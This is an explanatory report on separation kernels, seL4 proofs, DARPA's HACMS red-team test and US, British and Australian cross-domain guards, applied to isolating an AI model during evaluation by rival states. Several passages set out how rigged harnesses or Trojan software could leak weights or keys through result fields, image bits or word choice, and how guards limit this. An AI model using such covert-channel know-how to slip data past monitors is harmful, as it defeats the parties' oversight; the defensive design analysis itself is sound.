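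The laboratory's finding was therefore "high robustness", and NIAP attached the label "EAL6+" to it. Parts of the evaluation were stricter than EAL6, so the label doesn't mean that the evaluation was lax. But two states that had agreed to accept "any kernel certified at EAL6 or above" could argue indefinitely about whether this one qualified, whereas inside the United States NIAP could settle the matter by issuing the certificate.

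Foreign governments had no duty to accept the certificate, because international recognition stopped at EAL4 and the profile went beyond it. For this profile, the United States would accept only certificates from its own scheme. The profile also required NSA-approved cryptography and penetration tests by the NSA. A Chinese evaluator could repeat the other tests but would have to take the NSA's part of the verdict on trust.

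### The scenario that the NSA rejected

The NSA also advised builders on where to use such kernels. NSA's *Information Assurance Guidance for Systems Based on a Security Real-Time Operating System* (2005) dates from December 2005, and the agency posted a summary, NSA's *IA Guidance Executive Summary*, on its website in January 2009. The guidance describes four scenarios:

| Scenario | Data | Users | Risk of physical access | Network connections | Advice |
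|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unclassified to Secret | Americans with Secret clearance | Low | Limited | Medium-robustness kernel |
| B | Unclassified to Top Secret | Some uncleared, some foreign | Low | Limited | High-robustness kernel |
| C | Unclassified to Secret | Some uncleared, some foreign | High | Unclassified and Secret networks | High-robustness kernel |
| D | Unclassified to compartmented Top Secret | Some uncleared, some foreign | High | Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks | Redesign |

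The NSA advised builders to redesign a system like scenario D by dividing it into parts that resembled the other three scenarios. In scenario D, one processor would handle everything from Unclassified data to the most sensitive intelligence, in equipment that an enemy might capture and that anyone on the internet could try to attack. In several places, a single component would have to protect the country's most valuable secrets from its most capable adversaries. The NSA thought adequate protection would have to exceed high robustness and would probably be impractical.

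An enclave for rival states would resemble scenario D in most respects. The secrets are extremely valuable, an adversary writes some of the software, and a party hosting the machine has access to the hardware. The main difference is that the parties can disconnect the machine from every network. The NSA's advice therefore supports putting the model and the tests on separate computers rather than relying on one kernel to keep them apart.

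The guidance did not cover multicore processors. It advised that any device with direct memory access should pass an evaluation as strict as the kernel's, unless an equally well-evaluated mechanism restricts which memory the device can reach. An AI server has dozens of processor cores, and the advice about devices would apply to each of its AI chips.

### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

Green Hills's chief technology officer, David Kleidermacher, told Route Fifty in 2008 that the kernel could "consolidate different levels of security on a single PC", with Windows running on top of it. The company set up a subsidiary to sell the system outside aviation, to government offices and businesses. The profile was a poor fit for that market. NIAP's *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* (2007) called it a very good set of requirements for rigorously defined applications, but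 noted that it was not intended for general-purpose operating systems.

In 2011, NSA officials withdrew the profile because of difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on commodity platforms. The history of INTEGRITY-178B illustrates these problems. Its first evaluation took three years, and Kleidermacher estimated that it took ten years to build the system and prove it in use. According to *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, an entry in the sec-certs database of security certificates, the first certificate received one maintenance update, in July 2009, to cover a processor board for the F-35 fighter. The certificate expired in July 2012.

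Evaluating a separation kernel on an ordinary PC would have been even harder. A developer can get full specifications for a single circuit board and test its interfaces, but a PC contains parts from many manufacturers, who change them often and don't publish all the details. Green Hills' competitor Wind River had its own separation kernel under evaluation in 2009, but Green Hills remained the only company to complete an evaluation.

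According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), the NSA still called separation kernels "sound design choices for security-critical systems" and encouraged companies to keep using the profile as a reference. But the agency would no longer support certifying operating systems by themselves, and would instead look at the evidence for a whole system in its environment.

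That policy makes sense for an agency that can inspect the whole system. In an enclave, no examiner whom both parties accept is allowed to read the serving code or the harness. The parties would therefore need something closer to the older approach, a guarantee about the kernel that holds regardless of what runs in the partitions.

### The value of an old certificate

In 2020, two competitors disagreed in Aviation Today about whether the withdrawn profile still mattered. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, the German company that makes the PikeOS separation kernel, said that to the company's knowledge nobody had maintained the certificates since 2011, so any flaws discovered later remained in the certified products. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills replied that this was "technically correct" but irrelevant, because the main public list of software vulnerabilities contained none for INTEGRITY-178. He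 added that Green Hills based newer versions on the certified code and gave customers security evidence for them to the same standard.

Both men had a product to sell, but Jastroch has the stronger argument about the certificate. The certificate covers only the version the evaluators examined, so buyers of a newer version depend on the company's evidence and on their own government's review of it. An American weapons program can arrange such a review, but a rival state would have to conduct its own. The lack of published flaws is weak evidence of security, because few outsiders can obtain and study a proprietary kernel for military aircraft.

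Certificates also become outdated because attacks improve. No evaluator in 2008 could have tested for Spectre, which researchers disclosed ten years later. In 2019, the members of the international Common Criteria agreement introduced a five-year limit on certificates. Jastroch said SYSGO continually renewed its own with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and used the process to deal with new vulnerabilities.

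### European successors and the position in 2026

European work on certification has centered on PikeOS. EURO-MILS, which the European Union funded from 2012 to 2016, produced a formal model of a separation kernel and a draft protection profile for MILS operating systems. Its successor, certMILS, used PikeOS in its three pilot systems. BSI certified the PikeOS kernel at EAL3 with additions, then a newer version at EAL5 with additions in 2022. Both ratings are numerically lower than Green Hills' EAL6+, but they are standard levels that PikeOS formally meets, and its developer keeps the certificates current.

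The United States has not replaced its profile. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* still advertised "EAL 6+ High Robustness" in 2026, 15 years after the profile's withdrawal. In Europe, a common EU scheme began replacing the national ones in 2025. A 2014 revision of the international agreement narrowed recognition outside Europe, and members now generally have to accept one another's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product meets a jointly written profile. China and Russia do not belong to the agreement.

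No existing certificate would therefore bind both the United States and China, and each would have to evaluate a shared kernel for itself. They could reduce the work by using the kernel only where speed hardly matters. The result checker, for example, handles one number per run, so it could run on a slow, single-core board that both states had studied for years. The model and the tests would stay on separate computers, so the two states could upgrade the AI chips without evaluating the checker's kernel again.

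## The seL4 proofs and the DARPA helicopter test

Two states that trust no common certifier might still accept a mathematical proof, because each could check it on its own computers. The kernel with the most extensive proofs is seL4, which can work as a separation kernel. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA developed it, finished the first proof about its code in 2009, and made the code and proofs public in 2014. DARPA (formerly ARPA) paid professional hackers to attack a helicopter that ran seL4.

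### Four proofs

seL4 controls access through *capabilities*. As *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) explains, a capability is an unforgeable reference to an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, together with the rights to use it. A program can act on an object only if it holds a capability for it. In an enclave, the evaluator's harness could hold a capability for sending questions to the model's partition but none for the memory that contains the weights.

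The researchers wrote their proofs for Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. They proved four main properties:

- Functional correctness (2009): the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows.
- Integrity (2011): a program can change only the data that its capabilities let it change.
- Confidentiality (2013): a program can learn only what its capabilities let it learn.
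- Binary correctness (2013): the machine code that the compiler produces behaves as the C code does.

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that proving functional correctness, meaning that the code follows its specification, took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proof rules out common bugs such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. But a kernel could follow its specification and still let every program read everything, if the specification allowed it. The integrity and confidentiality proofs therefore show that the specification protects data, and functional correctness extends that protection to the code.

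The confidentiality proof added 27,756 lines and about 51 person-months, as *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports. Its central step compares two possible states of the machine, *s* and *t*, that look the same to a partition *p*. Let *r* be the partition that runs next in both, and *s*′ and *t*′ the states after it has taken one step. Leaving out some details about the scheduler, the researchers had to prove:

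*s* ≈ₚ *t* ∧ (*r* ⇝ *p* → *s* ≈ᵣ *t*) → *s*′ ≈ₚ *t*′

Here ≈ₚ means "looks the same to *p*", and *r* ⇝ *p* means that the policy lets *r* send information to *p*. Suppose *p* is the network partition, *r* holds the model, and *s* and *t* differ only in the weights. If the policy does not let the model send to the network, what the network partition can observe after the step does not depend on the weights. If *p* is instead the harness, which is allowed to receive the model's answers, the formula does not limit what those answers reveal.

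The policy can let the harness send to the result checker, and the checker send to the network, but not let the harness send to the network directly. The proof therefore applies to designs like Rushby's encryption device, which the Bell-LaPadula rules could not describe.

Binary correctness deals with bugs that the compiler can introduce. The compiler for seL4 has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, far too many to prove correct, so the researchers built tools to prove that the compiled binary behaves the same way as the C code. These tools support only some processors.

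### What the proofs leave out

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. They include:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The processor works as its documentation describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices with direct memory access are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality, no information leaks through timing.

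The proofs also depend on the configuration. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that a running system can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake among them could break security. The researchers therefore built tools that generate the configuration from a box-and-arrow diagram and prove that the two match. Two states could then check the diagram instead of every capability.

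Experience suggests that most of the remaining risk lies in the proofs' assumptions. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the developers report no functional defects in the proved code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unproved kernel code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in the kernel's cache management on 32-bit Arm processors that let a program with the right capabilities crash the system, even in configurations with a full set of proofs. Another flaw, in unproved code for virtual machines on Intel-type processors, let an attacker run code with the kernel's privileges. The next release fixed more problems outside the proofs, and the Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of them.

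Firmware starts the computer and loads the operating system, so an attacker who controlled it might load an altered kernel. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* disclosed a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic expected that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

### The helicopter test

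DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional penetration testers attacked the aircraft before and after the software was rebuilt. The testers had all the documentation and source code and took part in design meetings, according to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*.

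The helicopter had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for communications and the camera. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, describe how engineers changed them in three phases:

1. They put seL4 on the mission computer and ran its existing Linux system, with 87,000 lines of Boeing's C++ code, in a virtual machine on top.
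2. They rewrote part of that code in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors, and added new components to authenticate commands.
3. They rewrote parts of the flight computer's software but kept its commercial operating system, which had no proof. They considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

In the final design, the security-critical code on the mission computer had its own partition, and the camera software ran on Linux in another. Most of the engineers who did this work were from Boeing and were not specialists in formal proof.

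The six-week limit for the tests comes from Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, and from DARPA's *HACMS*, the agency's own account. The main results were:

| Aircraft | Red team's access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Six weeks with all source code | Took control in flight |
| Original helicopter | Six weeks with all source code | Broke in within an hour, and could have crashed or diverted it |
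| Rebuilt helicopter, on the ground | Six weeks, then access to the camera partition | Could not get out of the camera partition |
| Rebuilt helicopter, in flight | Rogue camera software and an infected USB stick | Disrupted some subsystems but not the flight |

The red team also failed to break into the rebuilt quadcopter. In 2021, the organizers of a challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference invited visitors to "steal this drone", and nobody managed to compromise its seL4-based system.

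The results are impressive, but the engineers had changed the kernel, the programming language, the authentication and the software layout all at once, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from seL4. DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" in the camera partition, but that guarantee depended on start-up code, configuration and hardware that had not been proved correct. The attacks were most useful as a check on those parts.

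The main danger in an enclave is that information leaks between partitions, but the red team was trying to disrupt or take over the aircraft and had little reason to look for slow leaks. Only the camera partition was hostile, so a covert channel would have had no receiver. DARPA also excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct, although a state hosting an enclave would have unlimited physical access to the hardware.

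HACMS also did not deal with harmful content in valid messages. Cofer and colleagues assumed that any command from an authorized user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) criticizes HACMS for not considering how apparently harmless commands could cause failures. A test score with stolen information hidden in it is a similar problem, because every message follows the rules.

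### Checking a proof without a shared laboratory

In *vCDS*, US Air Force researchers Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues object that even domestic buyers cannot check guards for themselves, because the specifications and evaluation results of existing cross-domain products are not available for independent verification. They propose running a guard on seL4 inside an enclave. Their design assumes a high side and a low side under one policy, but their objection is stronger when the two sides are rivals.

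Each state can download seL4's code and proofs and check the proofs with Isabelle on its own computers, without having to trust the people who wrote or paid for them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, supported a confidentiality proof that the company Proofcraft (2026) completed in August. A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt a certificate from GCHQ, but Chinese mathematicians could check this proof line by line.

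Both states would still have to agree that the proof establishes the properties they need. A specification can omit a channel, and a theorem can be weaker than its name suggests, so each side's experts would have to read the definitions and the final theorems, but not the million or more lines of proof in between.

The proof checker is a smaller concern. Isabelle's designers kept the part that has to be correct small, and a separate program can check its proofs again. The second check matters more between rivals, because a hostile author could write a false proof that exploits a flaw in the first checker. If each state wrote its own checker, the false proof would have to pass both. The step from C code to machine code is weaker, because it relies partly on automated tools that the seL4 Foundation rates below Isabelle.

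No software proof can show that a particular processor matches its documentation. The parties also need evidence that the machine is running the binary they proved. Each could compile the public code with the same compiler and settings, then compare hashes. An enclave's fingerprint could then confirm the match, unless someone has stolen the signing key. On a jointly guarded machine, inspectors could instead install a memory chip that both sides had checked and watch the machine start from it.

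### Newer processors, several cores and timing

Until recently, seL4's full set of security proofs did not cover 64-bit Arm processors, which some AI servers use. Proofcraft finished the integrity proof for these processors in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in 2026.

The proofs still apply only to a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. That design would let the model's software and the harness run at the same time, but it would not stop leaks through the memory bus.

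Proofcraft also made the kernel's schedule more flexible. The confidentiality proof used to require one fixed schedule for the life of the system, with a set amount of time for each partition. Since June 2026, a system can switch between schedules prepared in advance. An evaluation could use one schedule to load the weights and another to run the tests.

Sison (2026) reports that researchers are also working to add time protection to the proofs. A proof about the kernel cannot make up for a processor that has no way to clear its internal state, so the parties would still have to choose a processor that can clear it.

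### The size of AI software

seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Linux has tens of millions, and flaws in it remain common. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, describes an AI-assisted search at Microsoft that led to 33 officially numbered vulnerabilities. The researchers demonstrated eight ways for an ordinary user to gain full control of a machine.

The software for AI chips is also much larger than seL4. Nvidia's open-source Linux driver has roughly a million lines, and AMD's has several million, though most of those are automatically generated hardware definitions. PyTorch, a library that many model-serving programs use, has well over a million lines.

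Heiser reports that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If a million-line driver needed a specification 100 times as large as seL4's, the proof would take 10,000 times the effort, or 110,000 person-years. In the best case, splitting the driver into 100 independent modules would reduce this to 1,100 person-years, but Heiser calls that kind of saving highly optimistic.

### Proofs by AI

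AI has begun to change these estimates. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* reported that a language model had proved 52 percent of 660 important seL4 theorems, compared with 27 percent for earlier work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes models that made basic errors, such as misusing one of the project's standard proof methods and citing lemmas that did not exist.

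By October, AI was producing proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. A Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives the proofs' total length as about 180 million lines. The proofs rule out memory errors for inputs of up to 64 megabytes. The same month, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported that human experts using AI models had produced a proof about a complete Linux program for Intel-type processors.

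These results show that person-years are no longer a reliable measure of the resources a proof will require. They do not yet establish what a secure GPU driver would require. It is easier to prove that a library makes no memory errors than to prove that no information leaks from one partition to another, because the second proof has to compare every possible pair of secrets.

Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to choose what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck. In *Formally Verified Code*, Bowne and Spindler (2026) discuss a compression program that AI agents had proved correct. Automated testing ran it 105 million times and found two bugs, both outside the proved code.

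An evaluation may not need a proof of the GPU driver, because the driver and serving code can stay in the model owner's partition, as the camera software stayed in its own. The evaluator needs assurance only that they cannot escape that partition. That assurance would depend partly on the hardware that limits the AI chips' direct memory access.

seL4 would be easier to trust on a single-core board that only relays messages and checks results. Heiser's group has written an Ethernet driver with 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version, and has found that automated tools can verify components of this size. The board could even use serial cables, which do not need direct memory access. An ordinary serial link at 115,200 bits per second could carry 1,000 answers of 2,000 characters each in about three minutes.

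## US guards in service and the "Raise the Bar" rules

A board that only relays messages and checks results would be a simple guard. The US armed services have used guards in daily operations for more than 30 years, and many of these handle material much harder to check than a test score. Since 2018, the NSA has held guards to a demanding set of rules called "Raise the Bar".

### ISSE and Radiant Mercury

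One of the longest-serving Air Force guards began in 1988 as the USAFE Guard, which distributed only threat updates for US Air Forces in Europe. In 1995 the Air Force certified it as the Information Support Server Environment, or ISSE. By the mid-2010s it could transfer more than 140 file types, including Office documents, images and databases, according to *Cross-domain Transfer* by CSIAC, a Defense Department information center. At a 2014 exercise in Norway, it carried 12 channels of video with less than half a second of delay.

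ISSE treats each direction between two networks as a separate path with its own rules. The unit that hosts the guard chooses the filters, which can check for viruses, forbidden words, unexpected file types and missing digital signatures. When a file fails a filter, ISSE moves it from the queue to a human reviewer's inbox. The network with the highest classification is officially the "controlling" domain.

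At its peak, ISSE ran at 160 locations. *Cross-domain Transfer* (Gwin and Barrett, 2016), the second part of the same account, reports that the number of systems had fallen to 73 by September 2015 because organizations had started to share them. These 73 systems carried far more data than the earlier, larger fleet. One organization replaced 18 guards with three and moved more than a billion files a year. Having people review just 1 percent of those files for one minute each would take more than 80 full-time reviewers.

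The Navy's counterpart is Radiant Mercury, which dates from 1992. Its developer, Lockheed Martin (2009), counted 483 systems in the field. *Lockheed Wins $45 Million Award for Continued Cross Domain Software Support* (Nextgov, 2014) reports that the Navy put it on command ships and aircraft carriers, and that regional headquarters such as Pacific Command also use it. Lockheed Martin (2015) announced support contracts worth up to $90 million over five years, or up to $37,000 per system per year if the number of systems had not changed since 2009. *Lockheed to Help Update Navy Data Transfer System Under Potential $92M Contract* (Nelson, 2019) reports a later contract worth up to $92.2 million that could run until August 2029.

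### The path of a message

A firewall usually connects networks at the same classification level and forwards the packets that satisfy its rules. A guard forwards no network packets at all, as Adam points out. It extracts the content and sends it on in a new message. Suppose the planners at the air base order 400,000 litres of fuel from the supply clerks. A modern guard could handle the order in six steps:

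1. A program on the planners' side of the guard receives the order, ends the network connection and keeps only the content. Anything hidden in the packet headers goes no further.
2. A parser compares the content with a strict format, such as an eight-digit date followed by a quantity of up to seven digits. It rejects an order that contains anything else, even a comment at the end.
3. The guard checks each field. The date has to fall within the next 30 days, and the quantity has to be a multiple of 10,000 litres, up to a million.
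4. The guard discards the original order and writes a new one from the two approved values. A Trojan horse could have signalled by writing either 400000 or 0400000, but the new order always has the same form.
5. A second filter, with different code, parses and checks the new order.
6. A data diode carries the order to the clerks' side, where another program opens a new connection to the supply system.

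The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) built ISSE's successor, X-ARBITOR, around a pipeline of this kind. According to AFRL's fact sheet *X-ARBITOR*, the guard can connect up to 22 security domains. Administrators sign the rules for each flow, and the guard uses cryptography to ensure that data passes through the filters in the required order. For example, each filter could sign what it has checked, so that the next filter can reject anything without a valid signature.

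Administrators can add some filters to X-ARBITOR without writing new code. They describe the format in the Data Format Description Language (DFDL), and a general-purpose filter enforces the description. Smooks (2021), an open-source software project, describes a similar filter that sends valid data to its destination and diverts everything else to the security team.

Fixed formats are easy to filter because the designer can define every acceptable message in advance. The fuel order has 30 possible dates and 100 possible quantities, which makes 3,000 valid orders. A Trojan horse can therefore hide at most log₂ 3,000, or about 11.6, bits in each order.

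### Documents, images and free text

A word-processor file can contain a spreadsheet, which can contain a photograph with its own hidden labels. X-ARBITOR therefore takes such files apart repeatedly until each piece has its own filter. But the formats are so complicated that two programs may read the same file differently. If a file contains two tables of contents, the guard's filter might use the first and find nothing wrong, while the recipient's software uses the second and opens a malicious program. MITRE's *Formally Verified Parsers* calls such mismatches "parser differentials" and recommends proving that parsers work correctly.

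That is hard to do for a format as large as PDF. DARPA's *Safe Documents* describes a research program that looked for simpler subsets of existing formats that keep their essential functions. The program also developed tools that let ordinary programmers build verified parsers for these subsets, and translators to convert existing files.

An older British design for importing files also begins by converting them. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a presentation for government departments, describes an importer that turns a complex document into a simple format, checks the syntax and meaning of the result, and prevents any program inside the document from running. This protects the receiving network from malicious code. It does much less to stop secrets from leaking, because the conversion has to preserve the words and pictures the recipient needs, and those may contain the secret.

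In an ordinary color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each pixel has three color values, so a Trojan horse can change the last bit of three million numbers without visible effect. Those bits can hold about 60,000 words of plain text. The guard could overwrite them with random bits, but the Trojan horse could then hide data by making slightly larger changes or moving an object in the picture.

Filters for free text can block a code name but not a paraphrase, so guards send doubtful text to human reviewers. These reviewers, like the ACCAT Guard's, can miss a message hidden in the choice of words.

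Many users avoid transferring files. Adam reports that the most common cross-domain solutions the US uses only let someone on a secret network view a less secret one. The user's keystrokes and mouse movements go to the less secret network, and a picture of the screen comes back. This suits an analyst cleared for both networks, but two rivals could not use it to look at each other's secrets.

### How much a test result can leak

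The result of an AI evaluation can have an even simpler format than the fuel order. If the format allows *N* different results, whoever receives one can distinguish at most *N* cases. The content of each result can therefore leak at most log₂ *N* bits. The table gives this limit for four formats, along with the number of results that a rigged program would need to leak a 256-bit encryption key:

| Format of the result | Possible values | Most that one result can leak | Results needed to leak the key |
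|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | 256 |
| Score from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 6.7 bits | 39 |
| Ten such scores, one per category | 101¹⁰ | 66.6 bits | 4 |
| 1,000 printable characters | 95¹⁰⁰⁰ | 6,570 bits | 1 |

The limit applies no matter what code produced the result, so neither party needs to read the other's code as long as both trust the guard that enforces the format. The limit covers only the content of results, not their timing or selection.

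If a model passes about 80 of 100 tests, chance alone typically moves its score by around four percentage points, so the second decimal place (the final 0 in 0.80) gives little information about the model. A rigged harness could replace that digit with any other from 0 to 9 and leak 3.3 bits while the score still looked plausible. If the guard rounds scores to the nearest tenth, the harness usually has to distort the score more to send a signal.

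The format should also leave out anything the guard can calculate itself. Suppose a result lists the number of tests run, the number passed and the score. The score follows from the other two numbers, but a guard that checks each field separately would accept "1,000 run, 830 passed, score 0.41". The harness could then use the score field to leak another 6.7 bits. Bratus, in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, warns that programmers often forget to check such relationships between fields and recommends generating the checking code automatically from a formal model of the format. Here, the guard could accept only the two counts and calculate the score.

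### Laboratory tests and the baseline list

NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office decides which guards the US government may use. It also writes the security requirements, oversees the tests and researches threats to guards, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The office began work in 2017 and formally replaced an earlier office in 2019. Lockheed Martin (2010) announced that the earlier office had approved the Radiant Mercury guard for connections between Top Secret and Secret networks.

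A guard that passes its laboratory assessment goes on the office's *baseline list*, and US agencies may deploy only guards from that list. The assessment of X-ARBITOR took "months", according to AFRL's listing announcement, *X-ARBITOR*. Developing a new guard takes much longer, and Adam tells agencies to expect it to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars. When a developer changes a listed guard, the laboratory can limit its testing to the changes.

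An agency that wants to install a listed guard must still complete a four-phase site approval process. The agency confirms that it needs a guard, designs the configuration, tests the installed system and then monitors it, with a new accreditation every year. *Everfox Unveils Updated High Speed Guard* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Everfox completed the latest test cycle for its High Speed Guard in August 2026, but that agencies still had to approve the guard for their own environments.

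The office moves outdated guards from the baseline list to a "sunset list", and their users have to plan for replacements. Guards become outdated quickly because the NSA updates its requirements every year and computer makers stop supporting old hardware. Gwin and Barrett describe this as a constant problem for ISSE. A major version took several years to develop, test and certify, and its operating system ran only on certain computers, so the hardware could be nearly obsolete soon after the guard entered service.

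The NSA's authority over guards comes from the president. *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) confirmed the office's role and required agencies to tell the NSA if anyone broke into a network that hosted a guard connected to a national security system. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* replaced NSM-8 in June 2026. The NSA still tests the products, but it now sets the requirements through a committee that includes the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The president gave the committee 90 days to review its existing policies.

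### The Raise the Bar rules

Green Hills Software dates the first Raise the Bar standards to 2018. It is unclear whether a particular incident prompted them, because the NSA publicly gives only general aims, such as dealing better with emerging threats. The rules cover every guard that protects classified US information and every guard that American companies export. They rest on four design principles, known by the acronym RAIN:

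- Redundant: at least two filters check each type of data, so that one faulty filter does not open the guard.
- Always invoked: every message goes through every required filter.
- Independent: the filters do not share code, so that one flaw does not defeat both.
- Non-bypassable: no message can reach the other network by going around the filters.

"Always invoked" and "non-bypassable" also appear in the NEAT requirements for MILS components. The other two principles address a weakness of NEAT, which relies on each trusted component being simple enough to prove correct. A filter for Office files is far too complicated to prove correct, so the NSA requires a second filter in case the first fails.

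The detailed requirements are not public, but an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, copied on myctrl.tools as *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, explains what makes filters independent. Two JPEG filters, for example, should use libraries from different vendors and run as separate processes.

The benefit depends on how different the filters are. Suppose each filter misses 1 percent of malicious files. If their mistakes are unrelated, one malicious file in 10,000 gets past both. But if a fifth of the files each filter misses exploit an ambiguity in the format that confuses both, about one in 500 gets past both. Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake, especially if they read the same unclear specification.

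Guard makers have also turned to one-way hardware, known as diodes. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* argues that diodes are essential wherever a guard connects to a less trusted network. Owl sells diodes, but its advice is sound for attacks over the link.

Some of these guards also use separation kernels. According to Green Hills, a small guard that Collins Aerospace built for a Navy combat training system runs on a multicore version of INTEGRITY-178, and it appears on the baseline list as the guard's operating system. The NSA stopped certifying such kernels by themselves in 2011, but a kernel can still help a complete guard pass.

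### Cost, suppliers and secrecy

Owl expected the new rules to raise costs, affect performance and drive some vendors out of the market. It is unclear how many products disappeared. In 2024, Adam still told agencies that the baseline list offered many government and commercial options, one of which would most likely meet their needs. Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* describes one such product that has been in service for more than 20 years. But the rules seem to have narrowed the range of designs, since AFRL describes X-ARBITOR's design as one of a limited number that the NSA accepts.

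Even before Raise the Bar, keeping a guard up to date was expensive. Defense Industry Daily reported a contract worth up to $49.9 million for upgrading and maintaining ISSE. The government has tried to spread such costs by encouraging agencies to share guards through central providers. Sharing also leaves fewer guards to attack, but a failure in one affects many more users.

Supporters of the rules think the extra effort is worthwhile. In GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*, Baidwan, a former security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, calls the additional requirements for cross-domain systems and other sensitive technology "necessary friction". That view is reasonable for a government whose adversaries include well-funded intelligence services. But without public data on how many attacks the guards stopped before and after 2018, nobody outside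 the government can judge how much security the rules added.

Secrecy is a more serious objection for two rivals, because the NSA keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a restricted government network. This may make it slightly harder for an attacker to find out what the laboratories do not test, but it also means that a foreign government cannot tell which tests an approved guard has passed. Smooks argues that a filter's source code should be open to detailed examination. The source code of a result checker shared by two rivals would have to be open in the same way.

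### British and Australian guidance

Britain and Australia publish much more of their advice than the United States does. The Australian government released its guide in December 2019, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommended it to American organizations in *ACSC Releases Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019).

The current edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025), covers planning, analysis, design and implementation. It is a guide to managing risk and does not replace testing a particular product. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) had already warned that installing the recommended controls does not by itself make a guard safe. The government's security manual (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) directs readers to its section on cross-domain solutions when at least one of the connected networks is classified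 SECRET or TOP SECRET.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published 13 principles for cross-domain security. It developed them through pilots with public and private organizations and tests by commercial laboratories, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. Each principle describes a protection against a type of attack, such as malicious content or the unauthorized export of information. Companies could then explain publicly how their products met each principle, as Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) does.

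In May 2026, the NCSC issued new guidance with six design principles and stopped recommending the earlier 13 for new systems, as Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a cross-domain solution is a single box between two networks that removes the risk. Designers should instead study each data flow from end to end, assuming that attackers can find unknown flaws and combine them. They then choose a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

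Assessors still use the older principles to assess products. NCSC's *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* describes a method in which assessors work from published principles and claims. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT's entry into international markets* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which a private company assessed a British cross-domain product this way.

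A Chinese laboratory could assess a guard against the same published claims, which it cannot do with the NSA's restricted requirements. But a principle such as "content based attack protection" leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment, and laboratories in rival states might judge the same evidence differently. The two states would need to turn each principle into specific tests before either saw the product.

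### A guard with two certifiers

ISSE has one controlling domain, but a result from an enclave for rivals would have to satisfy two owners of equal standing.

The requirement for independent filters could help with this. In a US guard, one authority approves both filters, but rival states could each write one and run them side by side on separate boards. Each filter would receive the proposed result and rebuild it in the agreed format. A small comparison circuit would release the result only if the two versions matched bit for bit.

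A trapdoor in one state's filter could then block a result, but it could release only what the other filter had also produced. Neither state would have to trust the other's filter, although both would have to trust the comparison circuit and be sure that the filters could send data out only through it. If the agreed format were ambiguous, the filters might rebuild the result differently, and the circuit would block it.

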